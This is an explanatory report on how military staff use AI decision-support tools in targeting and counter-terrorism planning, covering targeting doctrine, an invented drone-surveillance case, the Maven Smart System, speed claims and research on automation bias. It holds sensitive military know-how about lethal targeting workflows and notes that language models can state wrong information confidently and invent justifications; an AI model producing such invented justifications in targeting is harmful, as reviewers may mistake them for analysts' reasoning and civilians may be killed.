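# AI decision support in targeting and counter-terrorism planning: how human staff use machine recommendations

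## How a counter-terrorism strike is planned, and where machine recommendations enter

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose whom or what to attack, capture or influence, and match a weapon or other means to each choice. Most of it is desk work. The staff (analysts, planners, lawyers and operations officers) prepare each case. The approving commander, who has the authority to order the strike or raid, then accepts or rejects it.

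Software has helped with the desk work for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of air defence, where computers help crews detect objects in the sky. Older programs follow fixed rules, such as a formula that always gives the same range for an aircraft with the same fuel and speed. Newer ones learn from data. In an example from *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report that the International Committee of the Red Cross commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel, a machine-learning program identifies a missile by its similarity to examples labelled "missile" in its training data. Both kinds are decision-support systems, meaning software that gives analyses, predictions or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. A machine recommendation is any output that proposes an identification, a target, a priority or a plan for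 a human to accept or reject. Nadibaidze and colleagues use the word "support" with caution because it presumes that the software helps.

In an invented example, a drone has circled over a walled compound outside a small town for eleven days because an informant says a bomb-maker's courier is there. On the twelfth evening, a program that scans the drone's video draws a box around a white pickup beside the east wall and labels it a probable match, with a score of 0.8, for a truck filmed three weeks earlier at a house where soldiers later found explosives. The night shift doesn't know whether the driver is the courier or someone with an innocent reason to stop at both houses, such as selling diesel for generators.

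### What is different about counter-terrorism

In a war between states, many targets are recognisable by their appearance, such as runways, radars and tanks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US military's targeting doctrine, states that the law of war obliges combatants to wear uniforms or other clear markings, and that civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Members of a clandestine cell dress like their neighbours, so the staff has to infer a person's role from his behaviour, and the same act can have several explanations. The ICRC warns that complex software may worsen existing biases against some civilians, including those who carry weapons legitimately, such as police officers.

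Real targets are also rare. Suppose that 4,000 pickups use the district's roads and three belong to the cell. The base rate, the share of real targets in the population a system searches, is then below one in a thousand. A program that flagged one innocent truck in a hundred would produce about forty false positives (people or objects wrongly flagged as targets) and at most three true hits.

Staff also learn little about their mistakes. Ground truth, meaning who was actually in the truck, is hard to establish when nobody inspects the wreck. Soldiers who raid the compound can question the driver and read his papers, but after a missile strike there may be only more video from the same drone. Governments keep much of what they do learn secret.

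After weeks of watching, there may be only a few minutes in which the truck is alone on an open road. Doctrine classes targets that offer such brief opportunities as "time-sensitive targets", and the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a wanted enemy leader whose location has just been discovered. A commander may accept more risk to engage one. But haste has known risks, and the ICRC cites US Army guidance on preventing civilian casualties in support of "tactical patience", which means deliberately slowing down.

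### Two cycles and two distinctions

The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide targeting into six phases, called the joint targeting cycle, which may overlap. The commander sets objectives and guidance. The staff develops and prioritizes targets, then works out which weapons or other means would have the desired effect on each. The commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result.

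Special operations forces use a cycle called F3EAD: find, fix, finish, exploit, analyse and disseminate. Faint and Harris (2012), two US Army majors with eleven combat tours between them, emphasise in *F3EAD* what happens after a raid, because the papers, phones and prisoners from one raid lead to the next. They also thought that F3EAD could replace the older Army models entirely. The Joint Chiefs of Staff instead treat it as a subset of the steps for fast-moving targets, so the commander's guidance, the target lists and the legal checks still come from the joint cycle. Small Wars Journal's *F3EAD* (December 2025), a short notice, still recommends the method for irregular warfare because it treats targets as nodes in social, financial and operational networks.

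Doctrine distinguishes deliberate from dynamic targeting by timing. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that the staff already knows about and has planned for, whether on a schedule or on call. Dynamic targeting deals with targets of opportunity, usually within the current 24 hours. In the invented case, the compound may have been on a target list for weeks, with a raid planned in detail. The pickup appeared this evening, so it is a dynamic target if it is a target at all. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the same general rigour for both, but concede that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail when the attack begins. It is hard for outsiders to establish how much less, because the detailed manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), is under restricted distribution.

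Strikes also differ in the grounds for suspicion. Faint and Harris write that a hunt may start from a known personality, a facility, an organisation or "some other type of signature". An attack on a known individual is commonly called a personality strike. A signature strike is an attack on people whose names the staff may not know but whose behaviour looks like that of fighters. If the case against the pickup rests on the courier's phone or face, it concerns a known individual, and the most likely mistake is that someone else is driving. If it rests on night visits and stops at suspect houses, the staff can follow the right man in the right truck for a month and still be wrong about why he stops there. Software can contribute to either case, by matching a face or a phone to a name or by scoring a pattern of movement.

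### Find and fix

In Faint and Harris's account, the "find" step establishes a starting point for intelligence collection. The starting point is often a target nomination, a proposal to attack, capture or further surveil a person, object or place, and it can come from the unit itself or from a higher headquarters. The analyst on shift does this work, and this is the first step that involves software. The software detects the pickup and draws a box around it, and it matches the truck to the earlier video. It may also rank its flags. If it raised forty this evening, their order determined which one the analyst saw at the top of the screen.

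Under the joint doctrine, an emerging target is a detection that deserves a closer look. The doctrine allows the analyst to discard it, add it to the no-strike list of protected people and places, keep watching it, pass it to the slower deliberate process, or treat it as a potential target that needs quick handling. Suppose she nominates the pickup for further surveillance.

A target developer (US forces say "targeteer") now opens an electronic target folder, a set of web pages with the intelligence, planning and legal information on one entity. The web service fills in much of the folder by pulling text and images from shared databases whenever someone requests it. A drafting program could write the summary at the top.

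Fixing a target means confirming what it is and where it is, closely enough for someone to act. Staff call this positive identification. Faint and Harris describe commanders massing surveillance on a single target to keep an "unblinking eye" on it. Analysts also build up a pattern of life, the habits and movements of a person or place observed through surveillance, such as when a pickup leaves, who gets in, and where it stops for long. Software can follow the pickup through traffic, link it to phones that travel with it, and predict tomorrow's route. If the pickup drives under a market roof and the drone loses it, staff following doctrine go back to fixing it, and perhaps to finding it. A program may then identify a white pickup on the far side of the market as the same vehicle. This is a new machine recommendation, and the previous eleven days of surveillance apply to that pickup only if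 the match is correct.

These steps can also take less time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that an aircraft with both sensors and weapons may find and fix a target almost at once, with much shorter coordination and approval.

### From the folder to the order

Several people handle the case before anyone fires. In vetting, intelligence agencies judge whether the target is what the command thinks it is. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that the commander thinks the staff could easily mischaracterise, or that may serve civilians as well as fighters. They advise against vetting every target because that would exhaust the agencies. The commander is not bound by the agencies' doubts. Validation checks that a target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders governing when forces may open fire. A board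 usually does this in deliberate targeting, while operations officers do it on the spot in dynamic targeting.

The lawyer, in US forces the staff judge advocate, reviews the choice of target and advises. For the pickup, the main legal question is whether the evidence shows a man taking part in hostilities or delivering fuel. The lawyer can question the analysts about the evidence but will mostly be reading what they put in the folder. The ICRC insists that a human make such determinations, whatever the software shows.

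Next, a weaponeer uses software that pairs weapons with targets and calculates the likely damage. A trained and certified specialist produces the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of civilian harm based on the weapon, the nearby buildings and the number of people staff expect to be inside them. That number may come from the same drone video. If the detection program missed two children asleep on the compound's roof and no analyst spotted them either, they are missing from the estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow the decision to be made on numbers alone, and if the concern about collateral damage is serious enough, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

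Operations officers then present the commander with courses of action, or candidate plans: strike the pickup on the road north of town, raid the compound at dawn, or keep watching. Software can recommend one of these or draft all three. Some platforms combine several of these jobs, such as the Palantir-built Maven Smart System, which US forces use to fuse intelligence feeds and manage targets. In an example from the ICRC, a single line of output contains a prediction, at 85% confidence, that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank and a threat, along with advice to strike it with long-range artillery. Identifying a vehicle, assessing the threat and choosing a weapon used to be separate tasks, often done by different people.

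The commander can approve, reject or change the plan. After approval, the crew and the headquarters keep checking the target until the moment of attack, and they must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful.

### After the strike

The finish can be a missile strike, but Faint and Harris stress that it can equally be an arrest or the disruption of a courier network. Suppose the commander chose the raid. Soldiers detain the driver and take his phone. Exploitation begins with a search and questioning at the compound, continues at a facility in the theatre of operations, and may end at national laboratories. Analysts turn the results into intelligence. Dissemination then takes it to other units, allies and civilian departments, a wider group than intelligence agencies traditionally liked to share with.

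At this stage, software can sort and translate the documents, extract the numbers from the phone, map who calls whom, and rank the contacts by how closely they resemble known members of the cell. The highest-ranked contacts become new nominations, and the cycle starts again.

If the driver was the courier, this is how one arrest leads to the rest of the cell. But if he only sold diesel, his customers are now treated as associates of a suspected courier. Careful exploitation should reveal the mistake, and is much more likely to do so after a raid than after a missile strike. But the cycle also uses its own output as input. Keith Dear, who had published research on the targeting of leaders, objected in a comment beneath Faint and Harris's article that F3EAD keeps going for this reason, even while it delivers less than its enthusiasts promise.

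### What the later staff see

The program's flag came with the text "probable match, score 0.8". The analyst's nomination might read "vehicle linked to explosives site", which is a stronger claim because it omits the uncertainty. Under the joint doctrine, target developers then condense the folder into a target brief, and the commander normally hears a summary of the plan. By that stage, the vehicle might be described as "the courier's pickup". The claim can grow stronger in this way without anyone lying, as each person condenses a long file for the next.

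The number of human checks can therefore mislead. The lawyer, the damage estimator and the commander each review the pickup, but if they all work from one folder that grew out of a single match between two videos, they will tend to be right or wrong together. Errors can also spread through shared databases, since the US target database copies its contents between hundreds of nodes. The ICRC cites Holland Michel's warning about "cascading errors", in which one faulty output affects every later function. It also cites his point that when a system merges many steps, its user is left to approve or reject a finished plan. The user is then mainly judging whether to trust the system.

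In a 2018 appendix on automation, the Joint Chiefs of Staff described a modest version of this. Weather data can pass from machine to machine and reach a user who cannot tell whether a forecaster has looked at it, so someone may make a risky decision based on expired information. The Joint Chiefs call automation "decision support technology" and warn against relying on it for expertise.

Human reviewers can still question a recommendation. The lawyer can ask for the original video. The commander can ask what besides the match ties the truck to the cell, and doctrine favours passing the analysts' reasoning along with the target. Some also argue that the software helps, because staff who can search more sources in the same time are better able to notice the fuel drums in the back of the pickup. It is harder to correct the program's failure to flag a vehicle. If the courier left by the west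 gate on a motorcycle that the program never marked, there is no folder for later reviewers to question.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The ICRC adds that the danger grows when the output fits what the user already expects, as it does in the invented case, where an informant had told the staff to look for a courier. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice, as when the staff strikes the diesel seller because the program matched his truck, although the drums were visible on the video. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it, as when the analyst watches the boxed pickup and overlooks the motorcycle.

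Staff can also err in the other direction by rejecting machine advice they should follow, which is called algorithm aversion. For example, an officer who remembers last month's false match might dismiss a new one unread and let a courier drive off with explosives. Because most public worry concerns machines that propose too many targets, people can forget that the rejected advice may be a warning. An officer who dismisses a flag that reads "possible children on roof" makes the same mistake, and the strike may kill the children.

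Calibrated reliance means following advice more often when it is more likely to be right. For example, an analyst would readily accept the program's matches from clear daylight video, where the program has a good record, but ask for a second source when a match comes from a dusty evening frame.

A single approval seldom shows whether an officer relied on the program out of bias or with good reason. An officer who accepts a wrong match from a program with an excellent record, and who has no evidence against it, may have judged well and been unlucky. An officer who accepts a correct match without looking at it has still relied on the program blindly. To tell bias from bad luck, an observer has to know how often the program is right in similar conditions and what else the officer could have seen at the time. Both are hard to find out because so little is confirmed after a strike.

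## The tools in use and proposed, as armed forces and developers describe them

In public, the people who build and own these programs talk mostly about what the software does and how fast it works, rather than how often it is wrong. The Maven Smart System is the easiest case to follow, because US officials have demonstrated it on video and researchers have watched soldiers develop it. Other armed forces have their own systems. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), names Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments.

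### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

Project Maven began as a counter-terrorism project. In April 2017 Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed a memo creating a small team to apply machine learning to intelligence. Under the memo, the team's first task was to field software that would do some of the processing of drone video for the campaign against Islamic State, to reduce the workload of the analysts who watched it. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017) reported the more ambitious aim of having computers lead the hunt for the group's fighters in Iraq and Syria by the end of that year.

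The first programs had a narrower task, recognising objects in drone video. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who directed the project, told a Department of Defense reporter that the team was starting with 38 classes of objects that mattered in the fight against Islamic State. That December, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the team sent its first product to the Middle East, a program that worked on video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. Recognising a truck in such video provides no evidence about who is driving it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists soon reported strong praise from intelligence staff, which shows that they found the program useful but not how many objects it missed or mislabelled.

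Google, an early partner in Maven, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, distinguishes Maven from the Maven Smart System. Maven is the wider programme, which includes the target-recognition models. The Maven Smart System is the platform on which users see the models' output alongside many other feeds.

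The platform took shape in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work, said that the first test in August 2020 showed "the art of the possible", though Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that it did not go especially well. Developers then revised the software in 90-day cycles and soldiers tried each version, at first in simulations and eventually with live rounds against practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) draws on interviews with soldiers and contractors and on a visit to one exercise. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and had worked with the developers to improve it, which is an example of calibrated reliance. But soldiers on a range can find out where the practice targets are, so they can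 catch a decline that an analyst watching a real town might miss.

Language models came later. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's model, Claude, to classified networks, and CSIS reports that Anthropic's models have since powered the platform's language functions. In 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "any lawful use" of Claude and to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. CSIS could not say which company's model would replace it. What analysts have learned about when Claude's summaries go wrong may not apply to its successor.

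On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) explains that this status brings a dedicated budget line and a place in the five-year defence plan. Virginia Burger, an analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, told the outlet that this is the most permanent position a Pentagon programme can have. Every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a region or a field such as transport) already used Maven by then, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

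Probasco told DefenseScoop that Maven lacked formalised training because it was not yet a program of record, and that the new status would signal to the services that training and maintenance were now their job. By 2025 the platform had some 20,000 active users, according to Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). So it had spread widely before the services organised formal instruction, although individual units did get training. The new status also worried Probasco, who thought Maven had grown so fast because it had so little structure.

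In September, Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that Maven now also supported logistics, readiness and budgeting. The Marine Corps opened it to every command, including the reserves, in October, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*; about 5,500 Marines had used it in a single month that summer. In November, Vincent (2026) found in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the Pentagon had renamed the office in charge of Maven the Super Intelligence Office, had removed most of its officials from its website, and would not confirm who directed Maven. Vincent also mentioned a directive to make Maven a program of record, but did not report that officials had completed the change.

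Officials have told reporters little about how special operations forces, who carry out many counter-terrorism raids, use the platform. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that Special Operations Command confirmed receiving the memo but declined to add anything. CSIS cites press reports that US forces used Claude, through an unspecified Palantir system, in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the former president of Venezuela, but does not say what the model did.

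### What goes in, what the user sees, what the user can do

The platform is still built on detection. Drones and satellites supply video and images, and computer-vision models draw a yellow box around each possible target. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* adds that blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. The analyst can validate the label and leave routine counting of vehicles or people to the software. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed the next step in a public demonstration in March 2026. Three clicks turned an object on the screen into a formal detection, which then moved into a workflow for others to act on. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that image classifiers can report a wrong label with high confidence, so any score attached to the box needs care.

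The platform also brings together sources that staff once had to consult separately. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024, according to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book on Project Maven is based on more than 200 interviews. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that such systems take in material such as sensor reports, intelligence reports, social media, data bought from commercial suppliers and military chat. The software connects and correlates this material, and the user moves between the sources on one map.

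Staff hunting a hidden cell would want to use this function for phones and people. A phone that travels with the white pickup could appear on the same map, and an old report that mentions the phone's owner could appear beside both. Either link could mislead, since the phone may have changed hands, or two men may have shared a ride. CSIS counts signals intelligence among the sources that a targeting decision may need, but does not explain how the platform matches a phone to a person, so a lawyer reviewing the pickup would need to ask.

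Once staff have nominated targets, someone has to rank them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that planners in recent air campaigns have built the prioritised list in spreadsheets and slides, with different versions at different headquarters. They propose a single shared list that every commander can sort and display as they like. They also describe systems that give an officer who controls artillery the likely threats, a priority for each and the units best able to attack them. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* shows that the US military now uses AI to rank targets in war, not only in exercises. Senior US officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026.

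To make that choice, the user selects a target and sees a ranked set of nearby aircraft or other assets. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack from the same screen, and watches the result. In the Army's version, once a human approves, the software passes the target data and the order to fire to the artillery's own control system. Palantir's demonstrations include a recommender that proposes munitions as well as aircraft. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco are more cautious about air strikes. They think software can assemble the facts about which weapons, aircraft and crews are available but is unlikely to match a weapon to a target reliably, and they would leave that matching to experienced planners.

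According to CSIS, the platform shows information on civilian populations to the people who choose the weapon. Together with the outlines around no-strike zones, this may stop someone from attacking a protected building. But it is not a collateral damage estimate, and the outlines would not cover the two children asleep on the compound's roof.

Language models work on text. Palantir's unpublished documentation, which CSIS reviewed, describes Maven Threads, which answers questions about documents the user uploads, and Agent Studio, which provides assistants with access to an organisation's data. Defense officials told Military Times that the platform processes about six million pages a day. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that language models can also take in thousands of detections and find patterns across time. After a raid, staff could use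 such tools to sort the courier's papers overnight. But a separate CSET report warns that language models state wrong information confidently and invent justifications for it. An invented justification may do more damage than a bare score of 0.8, because a busy lawyer can mistake it for an analyst's reasoning.

The most ambitious tools draft courses of action. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield situation, receives candidate plans, and advances parts of one from the same window. CSIS notes that the scenario was hypothetical and illustrated features that Palantir still planned to build. By March 2026, Stanley was presenting a live product. He went from a detection to a set of proposed plans to an order, "all from one system". Staff had previously carried detections between eight or nine systems.

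A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that Stanley's video was an "extended Palantir commercial" that misled viewers into thinking AI was running the war. DefenseScoop also quoted a former senior official who distinguished a platform for sharing intelligence from one on which staff do the targeting itself, and who thought program-of-record status could push Maven towards the second. Stanley's eight or nine systems are relevant to that concern because copying a detection from one to the next, though tedious and prone to error, sometimes required another person to look at it. A single workflow may remove both the copying and that additional look.

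### The speed and staffing figures

The best-known claim for Maven comes from Probasco's paper of August 2024. She wrote that the XVIII Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people, had matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled time-critical targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Another well-known claim comes from Manson, who put the platform's capacity at around 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 after in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). The table lists these with the other figures in circulation.

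| Figure | Source and date | What it counts | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 staff in place of 2,000 | Probasco, August 2024 | People in a targeting cell | Exercises |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | Army leaders, in Probasco, August 2024 | Targets chosen or dismissed | A goal |
| 1,000 recommendations an hour | Whitworth, March 2026, in Tom's Hardware | Machine output | Claimed capacity |
| 1,000 targets a day, then 5,000 | Manson, May 2026, in GZERO Media | Targets processed | Claimed capacity |
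| More than 1,000 in 24 hours | CSIS, 2026 | Targets struck with Maven's help | Iran |
| More than 2,000 in 96 hours | Defense officials, in Terrill, October 2026 | Targets identified and bombed | Iran |
| More than 13,000 in 38 days | White House, April 2026, in Arms Control Association | All targets struck | Iran |

The staffing claim compares the Corps in an exercise with a cell that worked in a real invasion in 2003. Besides Maven, the Corps had satellites and networks that had improved over two decades. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the achievement to 2022, while CSIS places it in the exercises of 2023 and 2024. There probably was a large change, since Probasco's team saw the system at work and interviewed many of those involved. But "the work of 2,000" is a comparison of output, and her paper, which deliberately omits the system's operational details, does not explain how the Corps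 measured it.

US forces struck about 500 targets a day over the first four days in Iran and about 340 a day over the first 38, so Manson's figure of 5,000 cannot be a number of attacks. GZERO Media uses the word "process", which could mean anything from drawing a box to completing a folder. CSIS traces a matching claim, that language models made targeting five times faster, to an anonymous NGA official in Manson's book. The NGA produced Maven's computer-vision models, so the official was describing a programme in which the agency had a stake.

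The Iranian figures are the only operational ones, and Maven's contribution to them is unknown. If officials and CSIS counted in the same way, more than half of the minimum total for the first four days fell on the first day. This suggests that staff had prepared many of those targets before the war. The first day's count would then reflect months of deliberate planning and the number of aircraft available, as well as the software.

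The two figures of 1,000 an hour refer to different things. In 2024 Army leaders hoped that units would make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Two years later Whitworth claimed that Maven could generate 1,000 recommendations an hour. Software can generate that many recommendations by itself, but the Army's goal also requires people to keep up.

None of these numbers measures how many flagged targets were false positives, how many real targets the software missed, or how many civilians died. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the campaign, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. The New York Times, citing US officials, reported that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. A count of targets struck per day would not show that error, whatever part software played in it.

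The figures are also a poor guide to counter-terrorism, for which Work set up the project. Practice targets and command posts are easier to recognise than a courier, and finding the vehicle may take only a small part of the time spent searching for a hidden cell. Because so few vehicles on the roads are real targets, a program that checks five times as many trucks would mostly give staff more false matches to rule out.

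### The case for adopting them

Supporters of these tools point to the limits of what staff could do without them. In Iraq and Afghanistan, drones produced more video than analysts could watch, and CSIS reports that some footage was never reviewed. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite imaging company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its pictures. Stanley said that analysts staring at a screen for 16 hours a day get tired and distracted and "miss things". Cukor recalled that staff spent about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

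This is a strong argument, and it concerns civilians as much as enemies. If nobody watches the footage from the second camera, staff miss both the courier leaving by the west gate and the family arriving in the evening. Even a mediocre detector is better than no viewer, provided that staff don't treat the lack of an alert as proof that nothing is there. A program also doesn't get tired. It applies the same threshold to the last hour of video as to the first, which people on a night shift can't be relied on to do, but it also repeats the same mistake consistently.

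The best argument about preventing civilian harm in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's paper involves very little artificial intelligence. When new information shows that a building is protected, one headquarters might move it from the target list to the no-strike list while another, still working from the previous day's spreadsheet, attacks it. A single list that updates everywhere would prevent this. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that large staffs with rigorous procedures have made terrible mistakes without AI, such as the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. They cite research on how AI tools could reduce civilian harm, grant that the tools could also increase it, and expect the net effect to depend on how well leaders build and supervise them.

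Commanders also say that people remain in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", while software turns hours or days of work into seconds. Supporters and critics disagree about how staffs will use the saved time. A staff that gets its plan in minutes could spend the rest of the day questioning it, and so review it more carefully than any staff before it, or its commander could ask for ten more plans. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see both possibilities. They warn that leaders impressed by fast software may underestimate how many people and how much time a hard judgement still needs. So far, officials have chosen to publicise smaller staffs and higher output. A unit that used Maven to double the time its lawyers spend on each case would be better evidence that the software leads to more careful review.

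The separate CSET report proposes, as conditions for adoption, that commanders decide where and when staff may use a system, that operators in lethal missions pass examinations, and that units recertify regularly. Each unit would also appoint an officer to record the system's flaws and its users' mistakes, much as units already report accidents. These records would be a first step toward calculating an error rate, which the public figures lack.

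### Planning work outside targeting

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think the focus on targeting has left much of the software's value unused. They argue that it could help with any staff process that gathers scattered data, weighs options and repeats on a schedule, and they work through two examples, the simpler of which is ammunition resupply. Guns that fire faster run out of ammunition sooner, and planners still work out resupply by email, phone and spreadsheet from unit reports that have a reputation for being incomplete. Maven already holds the list of planned targets. If it also had data on stocks, trucks and road conditions, it could keep a draft ammunition order up to date for an officer to review and send.

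Their larger example is the 72-hour cycle in which a joint headquarters plans a day of air strikes. Planners lock the prioritised target list 36 hours before the flying day begins. They also have to find aircraft, tankers and escorts, and issue an order that gives every flight its route, radio frequencies and refuelling times. One late target can disturb the whole plan, because the aircraft sent to strike it must come from somewhere else and its tanker must move too. Staff can use aircraft held on alert to strike a few unexpected targets, known as dynamic targets, but not dozens. One author saw General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion of Iraq in 2003, repeatedly frustrated by the wait.

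Parcel companies solve a similar problem every day when an urgent package arrives late. The paper predicts that comparable algorithms could produce a schedule in minutes and that people could review and correct it within a few hours. The allocation step now takes 12 to 18 hours. Language models would be used for narrow tasks, such as preparing versions of an order that allies may read. These are forecasts, since neither tool exists, and the hope of matching Maven's gains rests on the comparison of 20 people with 2,000. According to the paper, the data will probably be a bigger obstacle than the programming, because much of it is in slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep in their own formats.

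Their proposal has an advantage they do not emphasize, which is that staff can quickly learn when to trust a scheduling program. If a schedule sends an aircraft up without a tanker, a planner can find the fault by checking the arithmetic, and if he misses it, the crew will report it the same day. A dawn raid on the compound would need helicopters, fuel and medical cover, and software could help arrange all of them without identifying the driver. The risk depends on how commanders use the faster cycle. If they let planners add a target twelve hours before take-off instead of thirty-six, the analysts and lawyers who check it may have one day less to discover that it is the wrong target.

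## What theory and arithmetic predict about human review

People who argue for human review assume that reviewers will catch the software's mistakes. Since the 1990s psychologists have studied how people supervise machines that are usually right, mostly with pilots, doctors and students. Their work suggests why a reviewer might accept a false match or reject a true one. Even unbiased reviewers would face an arithmetic problem. When real targets are rare, most flags are false, so a reviewer has to be extremely good at spotting the false ones for most of the flags she approves to be correct.

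### Why reviewers follow the machine

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer to help them monitor a simulated flight with people who had none. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target while they watched a map and four gauges for 100 events, each of which required them to press a button. Half had an aid that announced the events and told them what to press, but it missed six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges never did.

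Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, and students with it missed 2.44. Aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Overall, however, aided students responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for unaided students. The 1999 abstract states that people without the aid did better, but in the NASA figures they did better on the events that the aid missed and worse overall. The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, so aided students did almost exactly as well as the aid would have done alone.

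One explanation is that checking takes effort and usually turns up nothing. When Skitka's aid gave an instruction, it was right about fifteen times in sixteen, and each check took attention away from the joystick. She tested this explanation against another, that people look at the contrary evidence and then discount it. Seventy students imagined an aircraft with one failing engine. The computer indicated one engine, the gauges indicated the other, and Skitka told the students how reliable each source was. They generally chose the more reliable source and on average showed no preference for the computer, so she concluded that people who follow wrong instructions mostly fail to look at the contrary evidence. If she is right, an analyst who opens the original video of the white pickup has already taken the step that people tend to skip. A much larger experiment also suggests that effort matters.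 The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a labelling task in which 2,784 participants corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when a correction took extra work.

People also become less vigilant when a system has a good record. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, an article about medical software, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift. All three conditions are common in a headquarters at night. Reviews of the research have also found more automation-bias errors with aids of steady accuracy than with aids whose accuracy varied, presumably because people remember to check after a run of visible failures. However, in one experiment, reported in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact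 of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants trusted a more reliable aid more and decided faster with it, but rejected its wrong advice as often as a less reliable aid's.

The order in which information arrives may matter too. An analyst who sees a box marked "probable match" before she has formed a view then judges how far the truck departs from that label. Psychologists call this anchoring. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The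 experiment can't separate anchoring from the trust built up by the first ten cases, and an analyst who has used a program for a month would be subject to both.

People also give up responsibility more easily when something or someone else seems to have taken it on. Skitka's students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made many more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66), though they reported this feeling only afterwards and may have been explaining their own behaviour. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 pairs of students in which both members had the duty to monitor made as many errors of both kinds as 48 students working alone. She cites earlier work by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors on a watching task as people on their own. A targeting staff is larger than these groups, and its lawyer can reasonably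 believe that the analyst has watched the video, while the analyst believes that the lawyer will ask about it.

### Why reviewers reject it

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes a "perfect automation" schema, in which users expect a machine to be flawless, so its mistakes weigh heavily and they come to underrate it. For example, analysts may remember the one time a program labelled a hay cart as a rocket launcher better than the hundred tractors it labelled correctly. Skitka's students also underrated their aid, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. They still followed most of the wrong ones, so an analyst who complains about a program does not necessarily check its output.

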